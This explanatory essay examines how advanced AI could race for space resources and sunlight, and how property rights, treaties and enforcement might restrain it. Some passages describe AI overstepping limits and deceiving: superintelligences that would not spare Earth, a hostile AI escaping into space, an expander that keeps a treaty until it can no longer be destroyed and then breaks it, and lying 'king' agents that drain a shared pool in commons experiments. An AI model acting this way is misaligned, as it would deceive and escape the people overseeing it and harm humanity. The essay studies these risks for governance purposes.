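If the economy grew continuously at 30 per cent a year for 31 years, $10,000 invested in a fund that owns a constant share of the whole economy would grow to about $109 million. If the owner spent 2 per cent of the investment each year, it would still grow to about $59 million, but its share of the economy would fall by almost half. Even a tiny share of the Sun's output would make people rich. One ten-thousandth of it, divided among eight billion people, would give each person about a quarter of the energy that all of humanity uses now.

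People with nothing to invest would depend on wages or public support, and rising prices could displace them. Machines would probably make manufactured goods cheaper, but they can't make more land on Earth. If a household spends a tenth of its income on rent, and its income grows 2 per cent a year while rents rise 30 per cent, rent will take its whole income after about nine and a half years. This danger may be greatest early in the race, while ports, power lines and factory sites on Earth are still useful to the machines. Once most industry is in space, the machines may have little use for land on Earth.

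Owning the field would not protect the sunlight that falls on it. Heat is a separate problem, because nearly all the energy that collectors gather eventually leaves as waste heat. If a swarm inside the Earth's orbit took 1 per cent of the Sun's output without blocking any of the Earth's sunlight, its heat would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A complete swarm that left a gap for the Earth's sunlight but radiated heat evenly in every direction would warm the Earth by something like 60°C. Sparing the Earth therefore requires directing heat away from it as well as leaving the gap. This would probably take few resources because the Earth is a small target, but the designers would have to plan for it.

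### Why cheapness may not save the Earth

The gap itself would let through about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) rejects the inference some people draw from this, that AI systems would surely leave the Earth alone. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not send a stranger $77.18 just because he would hardly notice. A superintelligence would likewise need some other reason to give up the light.

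Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that people could pay for their sunlight through trade. Trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If a machine can earn more from the sunlight falling on a field than the farmer's crop is worth, it does better by taking the light than by buying the crop, unless something stops it.

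One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of the essay, agreed with Yudkowsky about superintelligences that do not care about people at all. For those that care a little, the amount of sunlight they would give up matters, as Christiano's argument about mixed goals suggests. A system that valued humanity's survival at a billionth of everything else it could do with the Sun would gain more than it lost by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take power without violence, leave them a flourishing society on Earth and keep the resources outside the Solar System for itself.

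The comparison with Arnault is also flawed because he has to refuse nearly everyone. Giving $77.18 to each of eight billion people would take more than $600 billion, several times his fortune. But as far as anyone knows, Earth is the only planet that needs a gap. Still, this difference removes only one reason for refusing, and a system with no concern for people would not need a reason.

In a multipolar world, every owner whose collectors pass between the Sun and the Earth would have to cooperate to keep the Earth fully lit. If a hundred owners held equal parts of a complete swarm and five of them refused, the Earth would lose about a twentieth of its light.

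*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that friendly AI systems that stay on Earth to protect people could lose to a hostile AI that escapes into space and uses the resources there to build a decisive weapon. The defenders would have to gather enough resources to match it, so protecting people who want to stay on Earth could require an expansion they never wanted.

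People who kept control of AI could choose to leave the Sun alone. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thought that humanity would probably not dismantle the Sun under even a vaguely democratic system, because most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies.

### Filings for orbit in 2026

Companies are already competing for sunlight in Earth orbit, though nobody has yet built a self-copying factory in space. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. In its reply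 to objectors, SpaceX (2026) cited fast-growing demand for AI computing and said Starship could eventually carry millions of tonnes to orbit each year.

The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, and SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reported that no competitor had yet received approval. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, listed the known plans in May, when about 15,000 active satellites were in orbit. The largest were:

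| Company | Country | Planned satellites | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | US | 1,000,000 | FCC approved |
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | Filed with FCC |
| Blue Origin | US | 51,600 | Filed with FCC |
| Cowboy Space | US | 20,000 | Filed with FCC |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 | Announced |
| Google and Planet | US | 81 | Announced |

SpaceX accounts for about 86 per cent of the satellites in these plans. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* warns that moving AI into orbit could exclude poorer countries.

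The companies may launch far fewer satellites than they have filed for. An analyst told S&P Global that there is a significant gap between applications for radio spectrum and launches. SpaceX's own share-offering documents, which Shi and Christensen cite, describe the technology as unproven. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could compete with today's centres on price within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule.

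The project is also far smaller than a Dyson swarm. If each satellite produced 100 kilowatts, a million of them would supply about half a per cent of present human energy use, or one part in four million billion of the Sun's output. Each satellite has to come from Earth, so they do not multiply as Stone's collectors would.

The competition for orbits already resembles a race for a commons. Most of the plans include orbits that follow the line between day and night, where satellites get almost continuous sunlight. Shi and Christensen warn that approving such large constellations could limit access for later operators. Existing procedures deal mainly with radio interference and may not cover physical crowding, especially when satellites communicate by laser, as most of SpaceX's will. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction.

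Countries also register their satellite systems with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. For most kinds of satellite, earlier filings have priority and later applicants have to work around them. The union sets deadlines for putting satellites into service, to stop countries from reserving frequencies they never use.

The FCC also sets deadlines. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. The company had asked to be exempt from such milestones. Deadlines discourage companies from seeking licences they won't use, but they also push licence holders to launch quickly.

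### Who may take what in space

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II says outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or by occupation. A country therefore cannot annex an asteroid, but the treaty doesn't say whether a company may mine the metal and sell it. Some lawyers think taking the metal is also appropriation. Others think it is allowed, like catching fish on the high seas.

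The United States adopted the second view in its Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. The law allows American citizens to own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space, but disclaims American sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. China and Russia have not signed the Accords. On the American view, space resources already go to whoever takes them first, which matches the second premise of the argument.

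Sunlight has even less legal protection. Spacecraft have always used it without anyone's permission, and no treaty limits how much one actor may collect. Stone concludes that building a Dyson swarm is currently legal. That seems right for a small swarm, but MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for other states' interests. A swarm that darkened or overheated the Earth would almost certainly breach that duty, but no international court has automatic power to make a state take its collectors down.

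## Agreements, property rights and enforcement

No court can make a state take down a swarm of solar collectors, so restraining the fastest expanders would require new rules and a way to enforce them. Assadi considers two ways to do this, and one situation in which restraint would be unnecessary. A world government could ban practices that give their users an edge but that hardly anyone wants, or many separate powers could agree on the same bans and enforce them together. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could live as it pleased, however fast its rivals grew.

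### The chance that nothing stops the competition

None of these conditions holds today. No state has ruled the whole world, and international bodies have little power to compel countries to comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are trying to build weapons, but it has no army. A country that outgrew all the others might conquer them, though wealth may not be enough. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul.

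A world government would also have to last. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a million years, it would have to keep its annual risk of collapse to about one in ten million.

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

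If each condition independently had a 50 per cent chance of holding, the bound would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. But the failures are probably linked, since the distrust that prevents a world government also makes treaties harder to reach. If coordination had an 80 per cent chance of failing without a world government, the bound would rise to 20 per cent. A bound below 1 per cent would require each condition to have about an 80 per cent chance of holding even after the others had failed, or one of them to be almost certain to hold.

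The calculation shows how confident a person has to be to dismiss the problem. It provides no evidence about the probabilities, and it assumes that nothing outside the three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. That assumption is doubtful, because a race might end before selection had time to work, or actors with other aims might keep pace with pure expanders. If the chance of such an escape were one in three, the 12.5 per cent figure would fall to about 8 per cent. Assadi also scales the figure down for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. But the true probability could be well above the bound, because a world government might exist and still allow the competition to continue.

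### How ownership removes the reward for speed

Systems can coordinate through secure property rights, which can remove the reason to rush without anyone promising to go slowly. In the earlier example of two systems sharing 100 units of energy, each could burn 20 units to hurry and gain 40 at the other's expense. If each system securely owned half the energy from the start, hurrying would leave it with 30 units instead of 50, whatever the other did.

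The Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska went through this change in 1995. Regulators had long limited the total catch but not each boat's share, so every crew tried to catch as much as possible before the fleet reached the limit and the season closed. More boats joined, with better gear, and by the early 1990s the main fishing areas opened only two or three times a year, for about 24 hours each time. Crews went out in dangerous weather and abandoned tangled lines that kept killing fish. Most of the catch reached the market at once, so processors had to freeze it.

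In 1995 the government gave boat owners individual quotas, each a fixed share of the total catch that the owner could use at any time in the season or sell. The season grew from a few days to about eight months, and a boat that stayed in port during a storm no longer lost its fish to a competitor.

The total catch was limited both before and after the change. The limit alone protected the fish but made the race for them worse. A treaty that limited miners to a tenth of the asteroids, without assigning each miner a share, could have the same effect.

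Quotas also created a new dispute over who should get them. The government based them on past catches, so boat owners received a valuable asset and most of their crews received nothing. If AI developers expected a future treaty to divide the Solar System according to what each had already taken, they would have a reason to take more before anyone signed it. An equal division or a lottery would avoid this incentive, but the leading developers would have less reason to accept it.

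### Managing a commons without a ruler

The halibut quotas work because the United States can fine people who cheat. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, who popularised the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" in 1968, thought a commons always needed a state, either to manage it or to enforce private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many exceptions.

One was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Assadi describes. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart for boats not to interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and then moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves, since anyone who arrived for their turn at a good spot and found somebody else there had reason to object.

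In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared arrangements that had survived for a long time, including Swiss and Japanese villages that had shared land for centuries. They tended to have these features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people get out is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
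- The people who check for cheating are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

Some of the practices that help people manage shared resources would carry over to AI systems in space, which could probably monitor one another's mines and collectors more easily than fishers can watch a bay. Others would be much harder to arrange. A system that can copy itself can create a thousand new users overnight, so a list of who may use the resource would have to count owners instead of copies. Small first penalties work when offenders aren't growing stronger, but a system that builds more mines with every month of delay may be too powerful to punish by its third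 offence.

States have managed some agreements of this kind. Nearly every state has phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government forcing it to. But cheap substitutes existed and a country that kept making the gases gained little, whereas someone who cheated in a race for the Sun might gain nearly everything.

### What AI agents do with a shared resource

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether AI agents can manage a commons. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues put five copies of a language model in charge of a simulated lake. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled each month up to that limit, so together they could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Each agent chose its catch privately, and afterwards they could all see and discuss the catches. Two other versions used pasture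 and clean river water instead of fish.

Most of the fifteen models used up the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. That fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined after three months, although in some runs the other agents persuaded it to take less. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped.

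Newer models do much better at simple versions of the task, as long as no agent has more power than the rest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that regrew in the same way, then gave one of them special powers. A "boss" moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also moved last and could take everything that was left. In a final version, the king could lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds.

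| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so the difference between 40 and 60 means little, but GPT-5's fall from 100 to 0 is hard to explain by chance. The high scores among equals are less impressive because the immediate temptation to take was weak. An agent that took $3 gained one point but lost three quarters of a point from its share of what remained. In the longest-lasting runs with a king, the king took little until the last round, when it took a large share.

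Scarcity also makes agents take too much. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents drew on a shared energy reserve without being able to communicate. Agents from all three model families preserved the reserve when their combined needs were no more than it could replace. When needs were 20 per cent higher, the agents could have cut their own demand, but their requests soon averaged 21 per cent more than the reserve's maximum replacement rate. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained it if they had given enough weight to later rounds.

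These experiments hold the mix of agents fixed, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let it change in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had models write strategies that were either selfish or meant to benefit the group, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever kind of assistant was earning more. In a common-pool game, users in groups of four ended up with 91 per cent of the best possible welfare (on a scale where the worst possible is zero), compared with 15 per cent in groups of 64.

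Willis and colleagues think that cooperation lasts in small groups because some of them happen to contain only cooperators, who do so well that others copy them. If half of all users cooperate, one in sixteen groups of four contains only cooperators, compared with about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64. The agents were anonymous and could not talk, so the result applies to a multipolar world without institutions.

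Enforceable agreements can make selection favor cooperation over selfishness. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, and without such agreements the models consistently chose the selfish option. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A contract can require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point and the cooperator gets 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each gets 1. Under the contract, cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

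Contracts of this general kind, and neutral mediators that could act on the players' behalf, produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeated play also helped, but much less when partners kept changing. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection for high scores, cooperation became more common. However, the software always collected the payments, and most of the difficulty for rival powers is finding something that would do the same.

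Agents can also write their own laws, with mixed success. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents who shared a fishery propose rules as short programs, vote on them and live under those that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the group lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved was 75 per cent with laws and 52.5 per cent without, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. When the lake could support only four agents, the share was 2.5 per cent with laws and zero without.

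The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but usually voted them down. In this small world at least, giving the group shared savings to compensate the losers helped more than letting one agent pass laws alone. The savings raised survival to 27.5 per cent, nearly always with all five members still present. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised it to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

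### Hidden strength and broken promises

Rivals may fail to reach an agreement even when both expect fighting to leave them worse off. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states go to war when they could divide what is in dispute beforehand and avoid the destruction.

Secrecy is one reason that rivals can fail to reach an agreement. Suppose two powers dispute 100 asteroids, and a war would destroy ten and leave the rest to the winner. If both believe that the stronger power has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 54 asteroids from fighting and the weaker power expects 36. Both would then accept any division that gives the stronger power between 54 and 64. But if each privately believes that its own chance is 60 per cent, each wants at least 54, and no division of 100 asteroids can satisfy both.

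The powers could correct their beliefs by showing each other their weapons, but this can make the weapons less useful. A country that revealed where its nuclear submarines were, to prove that it could retaliate, might lose them in a first strike. Cryptography may solve this problem, because some methods let a person prove a statement without revealing anything else. AI systems might also find it easier than people to show others what they intend. Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about this, since the same technology could also make deception easier.

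Powers may be unable to trust each other's promises even when nothing is secret. A power that receives 60 of the 100 asteroids can use them to build more weapons and come back for the other 40. Its neighbour may foresee this and prefer to fight now. One remedy is a deposit that a power forfeits if it is caught cheating. If cheating gains 10 units and inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the deposit has to be worth more than 40 units to deter cheating. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed such deposits for climate treaties, and Assadi suggests they could also support peace treaties. They would work less well if powers could grow rapidly. A power that deposited half its wealth and could double the other half in a year would recover its loss within a year of breaking the treaty. Somebody trustworthy would also have to hold the deposit.

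### Enforcers that rivals build together

Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own and that neither side can call off. Each side could then rely on the other's promises, if it could be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the design.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard that could be. Contestants had to write a program that looked harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaved. The task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was software for a disarmament treaty. It had to compare measurements of an object with those of a known warhead and report whether they matched, without revealing the warhead's design. The winning program looked correct but could be made to analyse the wrong amount of data, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country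 using it could dismantle fakes, get credit for disarming and keep its real weapons.

A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, though the two sides could still misunderstand what the program was supposed to do. A modern AI system is harder to check than a short program because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by reading one another's code. Assadi replies that if such systems resemble today's, their code may be no clearer to them than human brains are to humans.

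A treaty bot also has to be strong enough to defeat any party that breaks the treaty, even as the parties grow. A bot that strong would in effect be a singleton with a narrow job, and the parties would depend on whoever had written its instructions.

### Actors that will not make a deal

Everything so far assumes that the parties want to avoid the waste of a race. Most racers do, but a pure expander has no other use for the fuel it would save, so it gains nothing from a treaty that slows everyone down.

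Giving an expansionist AI system 5 per cent of the Solar System in return for staying there doesn't solve the problem, because it could use those resources to expand. If it planned ahead, it might keep a treaty while the others could still destroy it, since being destroyed would end its expansion, and then break the treaty once they no longer could. The only remaining options are prevention and permanent containment.

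Speed matters a great deal. Suppose an actor with 0.1 per cent of all resources breaks an agreement and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else keeps the agreement and their holdings stay the same.

| Years after the breach | Violator's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 13 | 89% |

The violator passes half of the total in about ten years. Even if it started with a millionth of the total, it would need only 20 years. If inspectors noticed it when it reached 1 per cent, the others would have between six and seven years to respond before it held more than all of them combined. If inspectors noticed it at 10 per cent, the others would have about three years, and they would spend some of that time arguing about whether the evidence was good enough.

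The others can respond once they find out. If they also began doubling every year when the violator reached 3 per cent, its share would stay at 3 per cent. This threat may be enough to deter ordinary racers, because a cheat can expect a small gain followed by the race that everyone wanted to avoid. It would deter a pure expander less, because the expander would still have multiplied its share by 30 and got everyone else to abandon their restraint.

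### Why the rules have to come first

Enforcement becomes much harder once spacecraft leave the Solar System. If one departs without permission at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the police follow a year later at 99.5 per cent, they take 198 years to catch it. Even a beam of light sent when the police leave would take 99 years. By then the craft could have reached a star, built weapons and sent out craft of its own.

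In the 2015 chapter "Outrunning the Law", Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considered what such speeds would mean for law and liberty. If a government can't catch those who leave, it has to set the rules before they go. It might build the rules into the craft, or send enforcers ahead of the settlers, like the police probes that Armstrong and Sandberg had proposed earlier. Amending the rules later would be slow, because a colony 10,000 light-years away would wait 20,000 years for the answer to a question.

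The expansion of the universe eventually makes enforcement between distant regions impossible. Citing Toby Ord's 2021 paper "The Edges of Our Universe," Assadi writes that in tens of billions of years, separate groups of galaxies will no longer be able to affect one another. After that, nobody could conquer or rescue another group. Each region would keep whatever rules and inhabitants it had at the time, including pure expanders if they had arrived first.

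### Whether defenders will have the advantage

That isolation is an extreme form of defensive advantage. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for thousands of years while farmers took over the mainland. The farmers did not yet have ships that could reach the islands.

Distance might protect a settled star in a similar way. An attacker has to bring its forces across light-years and slow them down, while the defender already has the star's energy at hand. If the defender's advantage is large enough, a group could compete hard until its territory was secure and then turn to what it valued, as Shulman's Eudaimonians planned to do.

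But destroying something may be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram projectile travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light has about as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT. Fired from 100 light-years away, it would arrive about a year after the light from its launch, so the defenders would have a year at most to find and deflect it. Attackers could send millions of them. Destruction would gain little for an actor that wanted the territory, but it might be enough for one that only wanted to eliminate a rival. Carlsmith is struck by how often people tell him they are confident that defence will win in space, given how little anyone knows about such wars.

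A strong defensive advantage would not stop the first race to claim territory. It would make arriving first more valuable, because it protects whoever does. It would be most useful after actors with acceptable aims had already claimed most of the territory. In the Solar System, where distances are short, the advantage may never be very strong. A defensive advantage also does not prevent competition within a well-defended region. For example, a thousand AI systems might compete for the energy of a star system that no outsider could invade.

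### Proposals for temporary limits

Because the first claims could be hard to undo, some people want to delay them. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects that without new rules the allocation of space will follow "seizers keepers", and he suggests several ways to postpone that allocation. States could ban the ownership or use of certain quantities of space resources, or require international approval first. New space laws could include a clause forbidding travel beyond the Solar System without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects to need it soon.

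Some of these limits could be "if-then" rules that apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Nobody would have to give up anything today, and the experiments with AI lawmakers suggest why this might help. When Rehm put different versions of the same law to a vote, the law was approved 8 per cent of the time if it would immediately remove a member named on the ballot, and 55 per cent of the time if the removal would come only in a later round. Governments are not language models, but they may also find it easier to accept a limit before they know whom it will hurt.

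The trigger has to come early enough. If the space economy tripled every year, roughly as the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan does near the end, a trigger at 1 per cent of the Earth's economy would leave a little over four years before the two economies were the same size. A trigger at 0.01 per cent would leave more than eight years.

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim rules, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. They began negotiating permanent rules after five years, and those took effect four years later. At that pace, a trigger at 1 per cent would leave almost no time to spare.

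MacAskill also recommends that major new laws expire after, say, 20 years, or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, unless lawmakers renew them. (Computing may be the better measure if AI systems do a century's worth of thinking in a year.) This prevents one generation from binding all later ones. But any single power able to block renewal can end the limit, and the others may spend the last few years preparing to race on the day it lapses. A rule that stayed in force until the parties agreed on a replacement would avoid this, but would be harder to remove if it turned out to be a mistake.

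The proposals have little political support so far. American policy favours private extraction, and MacAskill says the people who could negotiate limits don't take rapid expansion into space seriously. By the time they do, it may be only a few years away.

### The dangers of control

Any authority strong enough to stop a pure expander could also oppress everyone else. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be far more stable than any earlier one. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. Its rulers could easily stay in power by refusing all change, because they would have no rival to fall behind if the economy stagnated.

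A well-meaning world government might still decay. Hanson has pointed out that firms, legal systems and large computer programs all tend to "rot" as they age, growing more tangled and harder to adapt. Competition normally replaces them with younger ones. A government with no competitors could decay indefinitely, and the measures that protected it from rivals would also hinder reformers.

AI could make mistakes permanent. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and they could restore an earlier copy of themselves if their goals began to drift. Assadi sees this stability as one way humanity might finally choose its own future. But whoever fixed the goals would have to get them right the first time, and people in almost any past century would have chosen some that now look terrible.

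Restricting competition would also mean forbidding the creation of some minds. Carlsmith compares an authority that eliminates future competitors to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Even a reasonable-sounding rule against pure expanders could be applied too broadly, because ambition and curiosity also lead people to want more resources, and a nervous government might treat every unfamiliar kind of mind as a threat. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least where pure expanders are concerned, and wants people to be honest about how frightening that is.

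The trade is worth making only if the control provides enough safety. If a world government reduced the chance of a disastrous race from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad, there would be no net benefit. Agreements among many powers carry less risk of tyranny, and Assadi thinks they may be more promising.

Even a narrower authority, which forbade only the creation of pure expanders and unauthorised departures from the Solar System, would need to know what every powerful computer was doing, because a pure expander could begin as a program in any large data centre. Departures would be fairly easy to spot, because launching a craft at such speeds takes an enormous amount of energy.
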